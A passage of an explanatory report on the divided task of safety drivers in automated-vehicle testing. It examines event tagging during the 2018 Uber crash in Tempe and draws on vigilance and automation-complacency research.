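# Watching the road while recording events: the divided task of test operators in automated vehicles

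## What a test operator does, and why recording is part of the job

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software designed to do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Companies and universities that develop such systems test them on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. This test operator, whom many sources call a safety driver, watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. The operator often also reads messages from the system and records what happened during the drive. Tagging means marking an event in the vehicle's record, by touch, voice or keyboard, so engineers can review it.

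On the evening of March 18, 2018, an operator for the Advanced Technologies Group, then Uber's self-driving division, was supervising a test car alone in Tempe, Arizona, when the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, tagged the event on a tablet mounted on the centre stack, and switched the automation back on ten seconds after taking over. In those ten seconds she had to drive, make a record on a screen away from the road, and hand control back. The episode did no harm, but the same car killed a pedestrian 19 minutes later, when the operator was not tagging anything. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the earlier sequence as part of the crash investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents.

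A disengagement is the end of automated control, whether the human or the system starts it. An intervention is the human's act of taking control. In Tempe, the system started the disengagement and the operator then intervened. Not all developers count these events the same way. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), from Alphabet's self-driving company, uses "disengagement" for any end of the automated mode. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) counts only unplanned takeovers by a safety driver or remote operator. Two fleets may therefore report different totals because they define disengagement differently.

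### Supervising a test vehicle and supervising one's own car

Much of the research on people who supervise driving automation concerns drivers of production cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. This is Level 2 on SAE International's scale from 0 to 5. An ADS begins at Level 3. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) describes an ADS as capable of the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within a limited domain.

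The two situations look much alike from the driver's seat. The car drives itself, and a person who is not steering has to notice when it goes wrong. Findings about glances, reaction times and the dullness of watching something that mostly works should carry over reasonably well. But the situations differ greatly in who is watching, for how long and why, so findings that depend on those factors carry over less well.

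Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, in a classroom, on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and on public roads with a mentor. They had to pass a written test and a driving test. Buyers of cars with partial automation don't have to take a comparable course. The operator in Tempe was also paid hourly and worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. four days a week, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks per shift, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. An owner who tires of supervising the system can switch it off and drive, whereas the operator's job is to keep it on.

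Test fleets also drive the same routes repeatedly. Uber's cars in Tempe mainly drove an 11.2-mile loop, which this operator had completed 73 times. Seegert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich made 26 rides in four days on one 9.9 km route. Repetition may teach an operator where the system struggles, but it may also make it easier to stop watching the road.

The system under test is also immature. Uber's operators had daily briefings on the latest tests and software upgrades, so what they had learned about the car's behaviour could go out of date quickly. In Munich the test car had 30 disengagements in 236 km, roughly one every 13 minutes. Twice the link between software and vehicle failed during a steering manoeuvre, and the car came close to the edge of the road. Seegert and colleagues cite analyses of California's records with rates from one disengagement in 5,000 miles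 to three per mile. At the highest rates an operator has something to record many times an hour, while at the lowest weeks might pass without a disengagement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that as the software improves, the driver most likely becomes less able to step in when needed.

The boundary between the two settings is slightly less clear than the SAE levels make it look. The University of Tartu's Autonomous Driving Lab in Estonia rates its research car at "Level 2.5", and the chip maker Nvidia has run test drives with a development kit that it classes as Level 2+. People in those cars do much the same work as test operators elsewhere, including the recording.

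### The duties in order

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the driving environment, supervise both the vehicle and the automated driving system (ADS), and take over immediately at any time. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the driver watches what is happening around the vehicle, how steering and braking respond, and how the ADS reacts to its surroundings. The definition doesn't include a duty to record events, which the developer assigns in the cases described here.

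Uber's list of responsibilities required more of the operator. She had to watch the road and how the car drove while keeping her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot over the brake pedal, ready to intervene if the car ran a red light, drifted into another lane, left its route or did anything else unsafe. The system often gives no warning beforehand. Seegert and colleagues include only disengagements that a human started, because their system cannot detect when it is operating outside its limits.

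Operators tagged errors and near misses on the tablet after they happened. If they had taken over driving, they were to pull over or complete the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor. They also filled in driving reports, and each shift ended with a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes.

Two of these duties conflict, because a hand cannot hover over the wheel and touch a tablet at the same time. Uber required operators to hover at all times in autonomous mode, but also told them to tag an event as soon as possible after it occurred, if driving conditions were safe. That condition left operators to decide, in traffic, which instruction to follow.

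A secondary task here means any task a person does while supervising the vehicle, whether or not it is part of the job. Tagging and watching a video on a phone are both secondary tasks. Uber required tagging and prohibited hand-held phones, but either task can take the operator's eyes off the road.

Some crews split these tasks between two people. Uber used a second crew member for recording until the autumn before the crash. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) describes how automated trucks may carry a safety driver and, in some operations, a second safety operator. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that rules approved on April 28, 2026 had opened the state to heavy-duty automated vehicles.

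### What engineers want from a tag

Test cars already record sensor data, vehicle state and much of what the software computes. One reason for a person to tag events as well is that there is so much data to review, and a tag gives the reviewer a place to start. At the Tartu lab, staff have gone through images and video by hand to find out why each disengagement happened, tracking the results in spreadsheets. Hein (2025), in *Automating the Classification of Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes this work as slow and prone to human error, and built neural networks to take it over. In the Nvidia set-up that Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang (2020), in *Developing IncidentUI*, worked on as a student project, pressing a green dashboard button logs the time of the event.

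A tag can also record why the driver took over. The vehicle's log includes the time when automated control ended and the car's speed, but not the driver's reason. The Tartu lab sorts disengagements into nine categories. Some are planned, such as when a pedestrian wants to cross and the driver has instructions to take over, or when the speed limit is above 50 km/h, the car's legal maximum in automated mode. Others are unplanned, caused by a blocked lane, a positioning fault or the driver's sense that the car is unstable. Several of these situations could produce nearly the same control data.

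The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car. In Munich, an expert attributed six of the 30 disengagements to over-caution, with no provable fault in the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some drivers take over more readily than others, and that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the software has not changed. An engineer who sees only the count therefore cannot tell whether the system has improved or the operator has become more relaxed.

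Engineers then use the records to choose what to work on. Waymo took cases in which an operator had disengaged the system and simulated what would have happened without the takeover. It published the cases that ended in simulated contact along with the real collisions. Nvidia used its disengagement and comfort records to improve perception, mapping and planning.

An automatic log of disengagements misses events in which nobody takes over. Mehta and colleagues give the example of an uncomfortable manoeuvre that the crew sits through. An accelerometer can register the jolt, but only the person in the car knows whether they found it alarming.

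Some of this recording may not have to happen at the wheel. Seegert and colleagues did not rely on drivers to tag events. They found each disengagement in the data from the vehicle interface, and an annotator worked out the cause after the drive. This is a strong argument against asking operators to mark takeovers just so that engineers can find them. The argument is weaker for odd behaviour that nobody interrupted, since it leaves no disengagement to find, and an annotator still has to infer the driver's motive.

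Regulation used to be another reason to record. California required companies to report their disengagements every year. Under the California Code of Regulations, they had to state which party initiated each disengagement and describe the facts behind it in plain language, and the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* had a separate row for each event. The department dropped this requirement in 2026 because it had concluded that such reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a system failure that keeps the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving, but not every cautious intervention. They still have to distinguish failures from caution, and the operator's account is one way to do so.

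### Tags, prompts and diagnostic messages

Recording places different demands on the operator at different times. An operator who tags an event after it happens has some choice about when to do it. Uber's tablet accepted three types of tag: something of interest outside (such as a stopped school bus), an unusual action by the ADS, and a problem with equipment in the car. While the car was moving, the system allowed only tags that took one or two touches. The operator still had to find the right icon, take a hand from the wheel and remember the event until it was safe to enter it. With Nvidia's button, the operator presses once to mark the time and can write the description later, after the session if necessary.

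Recording an event can draw the operator's eyes off the road. This off-road glance is measured in seconds, from when the eyes leave the road until they return. At 45 mph, Uber's top testing speed at the time, a car travels about 20 metres per second. A button in a fixed place might need hardly any glance, and speech would leave both eyes and hands free, though the operator would still have to think about what to say.

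When a prompt follows a disengagement, the operator can't choose when to record the event. After an Uber operator initiated a disengagement, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a nonhazardous one, and the operator was to press one if possible. During those seconds the operator was driving by hand, perhaps just clear of a hazard, and had to judge how serious it was. Nvidia's system displayed a survey about the cause of the disengagement, the car's position and the comfort of the ride, and blocked a return to automated driving until someone submitted it. The survey had no time limit, but a crew that wanted to resume the test had a reason to hurry. Nvidia's design assumed that a co-pilot would fill in the survey, which would be much more demanding for a lone operator.

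Diagnostic messages are the information a system displays about its own state or faults. Reading them leaves the hands free, but the operator must keep looking back at a display, remember what the software should be doing, and compare that with what it reports. Tagging an event takes attention after something has happened, whereas messages can take it throughout the drive, including while a hazard is developing. Seegert and colleagues had a separate software operator start and monitor the driving software, so the safety driver did not have to.

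### Where evidence about attention can come from

Job descriptions and design reports like these show what developers have asked operators to record and how, but not how long operators look away from the road or what they miss meanwhile. A crash investigation can reconstruct one person's actions almost second by second, but it covers a single case, and the operator in Tempe was not looking away to tag an event before the fatal crash. Attention theory can predict which tasks will interfere with each other. Controlled experiments can test those predictions by adding or removing a task while holding the rest constant, though they usually use a stand-in for the real work. Observation of partial automation on public roads can show what drivers do when no experimenter has assigned them a task, but these drivers have no events to record for an employer. Test operators can describe tagging from experience,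 though their accounts are limited by memory and by who agrees to talk. Guidance and fleet practice can show which combinations of duties developers have come to consider unsafe and how they divide the work, but they don't prove that dividing it helps.

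## The crash investigation: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

When the operator in Tempe began training in the summer of 2017, driving and recording were separate jobs at Uber. One person sat behind the wheel and watched the road. An event tagger sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unexpected system behaviour or unusual events in the street. The operator began as a trainee tagger. On October 25, 2017, Uber switched her to working alone. Less than five months later, the car she was supervising hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue.

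NTSB investigators obtained the car's driving data, video from a camera facing the operator, and a record of everything the tablet displayed and every touch she made on it. This let them check, almost second by second, whether her recording duties contributed to the crash.

### Two jobs become one

Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing tablets in its test cars. It told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more test vehicles, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for the person in the driver's seat to do it too. Tempe had 40 cars and 254 operators in ten shift teams. An average team of about 25 could staff 12 cars with two operators each, or 25 cars with one.

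Uber's second reason covers only part of the former passenger-seat job. According to the NTSB's operations investigators, that crew member also pointed out abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base. A better tagging screen speeds up recording, but it doesn't replace a second person watching the road.

The tablet covered the Volvo's infotainment screen in the middle of the dashboard and showed the route and the car's progress along it. Tagging an event while the car was moving took one or two touches, and Uber left operators to judge when it was safe to do so. The NTSB's final report gives no figures for how long tagging took or how often operators did it, and both would matter a great deal in judging whether one person could do the two jobs.

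### The last six seconds

The operator left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. and was on public roads for almost 39 minutes before the crash, including 7.5 minutes stopped in traffic. At the time of the crash, she was on her second lap of the test loop. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes, since she tagged the earlier disengagement and switched the automation back on.

The NTSB reconstructed the end of the drive from the car's data and footage from the camera facing the operator. Times are measured back from impact.

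| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | System reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
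| 1.5 | System places an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | System recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS |

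She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The ADS had tracked Herzberg throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and the company trained operators to expect them.

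Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it worried that an immature system would brake or swerve violently for hazards that were not there. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the ADS still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after the pause, it would only begin to slow gradually. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began, and the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on.

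Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also off, because Uber's design disabled them whenever its automated driving system was in control. This left the operator as the main safeguard against a failure she could discover in time only by watching the road.

### The dispute over what she was looking at

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, along the stretch of N. Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

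The operator told NTSB investigators that she had been attending to and using the tablet moments before the crash. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat. If her account had been accurate, Tempe would be a direct example of test equipment drawing an operator's eyes from the road.

The tablet's data contradict her account of interacting with it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation's supporting file, puts her last input 19 minutes before the crash. After that, the tablet displayed nothing that required her to respond. She therefore could not have been tagging events in those 19 minutes, though she might still have looked at the tablet, because an operator can watch a moving map without touching it.

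The operator kept looking at an area below the tablet. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Investigators later found a slot there that could hold a phone where it was easily visible from the driver's seat, but they could not confirm from the video that her phone was in it.

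Streaming records show that the operator's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which includes the whole time on public roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) identified the programme from the Tempe police report. Police wrote that her face sometimes appeared to react, with a smirk or a laugh, as she looked down near her right knee, according to Quartz's *The safety driver in the self-driving Uber crash*. The records can't establish that she was watching rather than listening, and her expressions are open to interpretation. But together with the direction of her gaze, the records make a personal phone the most likely explanation for her looking down, and the NTSB accepted that explanation.

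Her lawyers later said in a letter to the county attorney that she had been monitoring work-related chat messages on her work phone and not watching any programme on her personal one, as ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reported. This is hard to reconcile with what she had told investigators early on. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, she said that she had been monitoring the system's interface and that neither phone was in use until she called 911.

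If the operator was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, she was still doing a secondary task, but one connected with her job. Uber's phone policy banned hand-held devices and texting while driving, yet it let operators use a mounted, hands-free device for official duties such as navigation. Some of the distraction would therefore have come from the way Uber ran its tests, though not from the task of tagging events.

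Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Her defence argued in a court motion that Uber had knowingly put the public and its backup drivers at risk to stay competitive, Phoenix New Times reported. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), so no jury decided which of the two phones she had been looking at. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour, LAist reported.

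### Diagnostic messages

The explanation that the operator had been looking at a work screen seemed more plausible in May 2018 than it did after the NTSB examined the phone records. In its preliminary account, the NTSB described the operator as "responsible for monitoring diagnostic messages" on the centre display and for tagging events of interest. Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor at Arizona State University, told KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* that this was contradictory, because Uber had disabled emergency braking in reliance on an attentive operator but also required that operator to monitor data, which took her attention away.

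Uber disputed the description. An unnamed spokesperson told Phoenix New Times, for its article *NTSB Report Suggests Uber's Backup Driver More at Fault Than Car*, that the company did not train backup drivers to look at diagnostics while the car was moving. When the car left autonomous mode, an alert sounded and a message appeared on the display, but drivers did not have to do anything with it. The spokesperson said the drivers' focus was "first and foremost" on the road ahead.

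The NTSB's final list of duties includes monitoring "the operation of the ADS" but does not mention diagnostic messages. That monitoring might include reading some of these messages, so it remains partly unclear how much operators read while driving. This matters little for the crash itself, since the system had no faults and produced no diagnostic messages at the time.

Uber's denial also does not cover tagging, since the company did tell operators to tag events on the road. Karam's objection applies to tagging even if the preliminary description of the diagnostic work was wrong.

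### How much time a tag could have taken

Before the NTSB estimated how long an attentive operator would have had to respond, police and investigators checked what the operator could have seen. Four nights after the crash, at about the same hour, an officer drove the same SUV at 5 mph towards another officer, who wore dark clothing and held a bicycle. The driver could see the other officer when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. Seeing someone is easier for a driver at 5 mph who knows where to look than for one at 44 mph on a routine lap, but the test showed that darkness had not hidden Herzberg until the last moment. Investigators also found that nothing blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

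The investigators then took the curve into account. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane, so even an attentive operator might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had reached the straight section and Herzberg had just entered the left through lane. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped the car in time by applying full brakes within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection.

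These figures seem to come from subtracting the time the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact. The NTSB estimated that the SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, the average deceleration police had found it could achieve there. Subtracting 2.1 from 5.6 gives exactly 3.5, but subtracting it from 3.9 gives 1.8, a tenth of a second less than the published figure.

Subtracting one time from the other is too strict, however. The 3.9 seconds describe a car that hardly slows down, whereas a car under full braking covers the same ground more slowly. The operator therefore has longer before she must brake, and a calculation by distance gives the amount:

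- At 44 mph, the car travels 64.5 feet per second.
- At 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared, its stopping distance is 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet.
- Of the 243 feet to the point of impact, 173 remain before full braking has to start.
- The car covers 173 feet in about 2.7 seconds.

Volvo's simulations fit this longer figure better. Volvo modelled what its emergency braking would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before the actual impact, or about 2.5 seconds after the car left the curve. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady pace, so it is a rough check.

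An operator also needs time to react, assumed here to be 1 to 1.5 seconds to recognise the hazard and apply the brakes. The response margin is how long an operator can look away after a hazard appears and still react soon enough to avoid the crash. Here it is 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, or 0.4 to 0.9 seconds if the NTSB's stricter figure is right.

The operator's reaction times suggest that this allowance is not too generous. She looked up about one second before impact, turned the wheel just before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. She therefore took roughly one second to steer after looking up, and about 1.7 seconds to brake.

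Suppose she had looked at the tablet to make a legitimate tag just as the car left the curve. The table uses the distance calculation and assumes a steady 44 mph until full braking begins.

| Time looking at the tablet | Braking starts after the curve | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 2.0 to 2.5 seconds | Car stops about 10 to 45 feet short |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.5 to 3.0 seconds | Car stops about 10 feet short, or hits at up to about 24 mph |
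| 2 seconds | 3.0 to 3.5 seconds | Car hits at about 24 to 38 mph |
| 3 seconds | 4.0 seconds or later | Car hits before braking starts |

A difference of about a second could have determined whether tagging an event was harmless or fatal. If the operator had looked away earlier, when the radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, there would have been 4.3 seconds until full braking had to start, with a response margin of roughly 2.8 to 3.3 seconds. The operator looked away for about five seconds, which was too long from either starting point.

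Tagging an event at that point might not have broken Uber's rules. The road was dry and lit, and an operator coming out of the curve could reasonably have thought it safe to touch the screen once or twice. The instruction relied on her judgement of the road just before she looked away, but the danger was that conditions might change while she was looking at the screen. Whether she could have entered the tag within the margin depends on how long operators took to find the icon, touch it and look back. A single touch might take under a second for someone who knows the screen, or much longer for someone deciding which type of event to enter.

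### What the NTSB made of the job

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also named contributing factors at Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign legal fault, so its conclusion about the phone concerns the cause of the crash, while the later guilty plea concerns the operator's legal responsibility.

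The NTSB concluded that Uber's tablet had made monitoring the automation less complex, but that removing the second person had increased the demands on the remaining operator and taken away a layer of safety. A lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, "even if infrequently". This is the investigation's most direct criticism of combining tagging events with watching the road. The NTSB based it on a comparison of the old and new crews' duties and did not compare how well operators watched the road under the two arrangements.

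Removing the second person from the car could have contributed to the crash even if tagging did not. In the NTSB's view, that person might spot a hazard and also reminded the operator of her responsibilities. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and the operator would have found it much harder to play a television show with someone beside her. The evidence from Tempe supports this explanation better than the idea that recording work overloaded the operator, because she had nothing to record in those 19 minutes.

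We can only guess what the operator would have done with a colleague in the car. She had trained and worked in two-person crews before October 2017, and Uber's cars already had inward-facing cameras, so video from those months might have offered a comparison. Investigators found no sign that the company had reviewed any recording of her before the crash.

The role of complacency is also less certain than the finding suggests. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but it also described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. She started a show before reaching the public road, so she had not simply drifted into inattention during a dull drive. Still, experience may have made the choice feel safe. She had supervised the car in autonomous mode for 152 hours, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research on complacency, covered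 in the next section, gives reasons to expect weaker checking after a long run without trouble, but it can't establish why this operator chose to look at a phone.

Uber's cameras could have revealed phone use, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissing all 18. Uber therefore knew of the problem before the crash, but the count is a poor measure of how common phone use was because nobody had checked a regular sample of recordings. The operator in Tempe had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

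Uber's wider crash record does not show whether one-person crews were more dangerous. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only two. Uber used both crew arrangements during that period, but the NTSB did not give the number of incidents or the miles driven under each, which a comparison would need. Even with those figures, a comparison might not reveal much, because the test car hit something in so few cases.

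The case for treating tagging as a hazard therefore rests on the time budget and the NTSB's reasoning about duties. The Tempe investigation did not measure whether tagging caused the operator to miss anything. The operator's only recorded tag of the trip came just after she had taken manual control, and the final report doesn't state how long she looked at the tablet to make it. Even a timed glance would have come from one operator on one night, and it couldn't show whether other operators were quicker or chose better moments.

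Among its six recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to plan for operator inattentiveness, and asked the federal road safety regulator to assess whether test plans included adequate monitoring of operators. None of the six dealt directly with tagging or required a second crew member, so a developer could follow that advice and still have one person watch the road and tag events.

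### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency, while the one in the passenger seat tagged events on the tablet and acted as a second observer.

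After the crash, Uber kept the tablet but gave the tagging to a second operator. It had defended using a single operator partly on the grounds that the tablet made the work simple, and its decision to split the jobs again suggests that it no longer considered this a good enough reason to combine them. The change does not show that tagging in particular was the problem, because the second operator also brought back an extra pair of eyes and the company of a colleague.

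According to the NTSB's operations investigators, the internal review also recommended checking the tablet interface against good practice for supervising self-driving vehicles, and setting up a formal process to approve and test interface changes before they reached the whole fleet. Such a process could have examined the merger of the two jobs, for instance by timing operators' glances as they made tags in a parked car or on a closed course.

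Uber also installed cameras that monitored the driver's attention while the car was moving. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report with video to review. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. New training covered distraction, fatigue and communication between the two crew members. The company also kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on during automated driving and removed the one-second suppression.

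Uber made so many changes at once, and tested on a slower and shorter route, that no one could tell from its later testing which changes mattered most. The NTSB judged that the second operator and real-time monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. Judging whether such measures work in other fleets requires evidence on crew practice and driver monitoring.

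## What attention theory predicts about watching and recording together

A test operator has to keep watching for a failure that may not come for hours, while also recording anything unusual that happens. Psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War and have built several theories of how people share attention between tasks. Hardly any of that work involved anything like a tagging screen. The closest case is a logbook in an industrial control room, so applying the theories to tagging is mostly inference.

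### Watching for something rare

British radar observers flew long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in single steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 book on the crews of armoured vehicles, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

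The longer people keep watch, the fewer rare signals they detect or the more slowly they respond to them. This is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to two hours in the driver's seat before a break, which would come long after the decline was usually complete.

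People watching for a rare signal do worse when many harmless events surround it, when those events come at irregular times, and when the signal could appear anywhere. Urban traffic meets all three conditions. But a pedestrian in the road is a much stronger signal than a double step of a clock hand, and strong signals are easier to detect throughout a watch.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell a signal from the background and their willingness to report one, and either can decline. In many vigilance experiments the ability held up but the willingness fell, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were. A test operator might similarly see someone step off the kerb but wait a little longer before taking over, because the car coped the last hundred times.

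### Whether a tag tires the operator or wakes them up

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes two competing theories of the decrement. According to the overload theory, holding attention on one thing for a long time is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. According to the underload theory, the task is so monotonous that the mind drifts to something more interesting.

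These theories make opposite predictions about how tagging affects watching. If watching drains a limited supply of attention, each tag drains it further, because the operator has to remember the event and decide what type it was. The operator would then watch less well both during and after each tag, and the loss would grow through the shift. If monotony is the problem, a tag every few minutes would break it up, and looking for events to tag would give the operator a reason to keep watching the road.

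Some laboratory evidence supports the view that recording events helps operators watch the road. People detect a larger share of signals when signals come more often, and people who have practised with frequent signals still do better once the signals become rare. An operator who tags hesitant turns and stopped school buses has many more things to find than one who only waits for an emergency. But people also pay more attention to places where they expect signals. An operator looking for odd steering might pay less attention to the pavement, where the next emergency could start.

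Experiments that made the watching more complex had mixed results. When Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers still missed many signals. Loeb and his co-workers found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which performance again declined over time. If that result carries over to test cars, an occasional simple tag might help, while frequent or complicated ones might do harm. But none of these experiments made people look away from the display to record what they had seen, which is the obvious drawback of a touchscreen.

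The overload and underload theories are less distinct than their names suggest. Chong and Baldwin note that researchers still don't agree on what a "cognitive resource" is after decades of work. The brain uses nearly the same amount of energy at work and at rest, so resources can't simply be energy. They suggest that load builds up on the connections between neurons during a long watch, and that overload and underload may be two kinds of fatigue rather than competing explanations of one kind. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) combines the two theories by describing a low-demand task as one that itself depletes attention. The review covers drivers supervising partial automation but excludes studies that required or allowed secondary tasks, so it can't show what tagging adds.

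An experiment could distinguish the two theories by testing whether operators who tag events detect hazards between tags better or worse than operators who have nothing to record. The overload theory predicts that the operators who tag will do worse, while the underload theory allows that they could do better. Measuring only the hazards they miss while looking at the screen would not distinguish the theories, because both predict worse detection then.

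### Bainbridge and the logbook

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where automation had left people to monitor a process and take over in abnormal conditions. She argued that a designer who removes the operator wherever possible still leaves behind the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. Tagging fits this description well because the test car can record when a human took over but not why. The operator, who is also the safeguard against a crash, has to record the reason.

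Bainbridge also wrote that requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to make them attend to a steady process, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This is the most direct comment on tagging in the older literature, and it counts against the idea that any recording task keeps a person engaged. She offered it as an observation, without experimental evidence. A log of routine readings also differs from an event tag, because an operator can copy a number without understanding it but can't easily tag a near miss without having noticed one. Her objection applies better to a prompt that always asks the same question, because an operator may learn to press the same icon every time.

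Bainbridge argued that something is usually wrong when a person has to take control, so that moment calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Uber's ten-second prompt after an operator's takeover added a task at that moment. She also described how operators build up a working picture of the process over time. Workers in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Traffic changes faster than a chemical plant, and a test operator probably rebuilds the picture in seconds, but looking at a tablet still leaves a gap in it.

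Bainbridge overstated the limits of monitoring. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". A loss of about 10 percent in detection over half an hour is serious if the thing missed is a pedestrian, but it doesn't make the task impossible. Her conclusion that automatic alarms should help with monitoring doesn't depend on the task being impossible.

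In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) interpret Bainbridge's "irony" as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. They apply the idea beyond automation, to the training, procedures and design that human factors engineers rely on. Uber's tagging tablet could be an example, because it made recording simpler, which became a reason to remove the second person from the car.

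### Why complacency grows when there is something else to do

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how automation complacency affects performance. Forty people each flew four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

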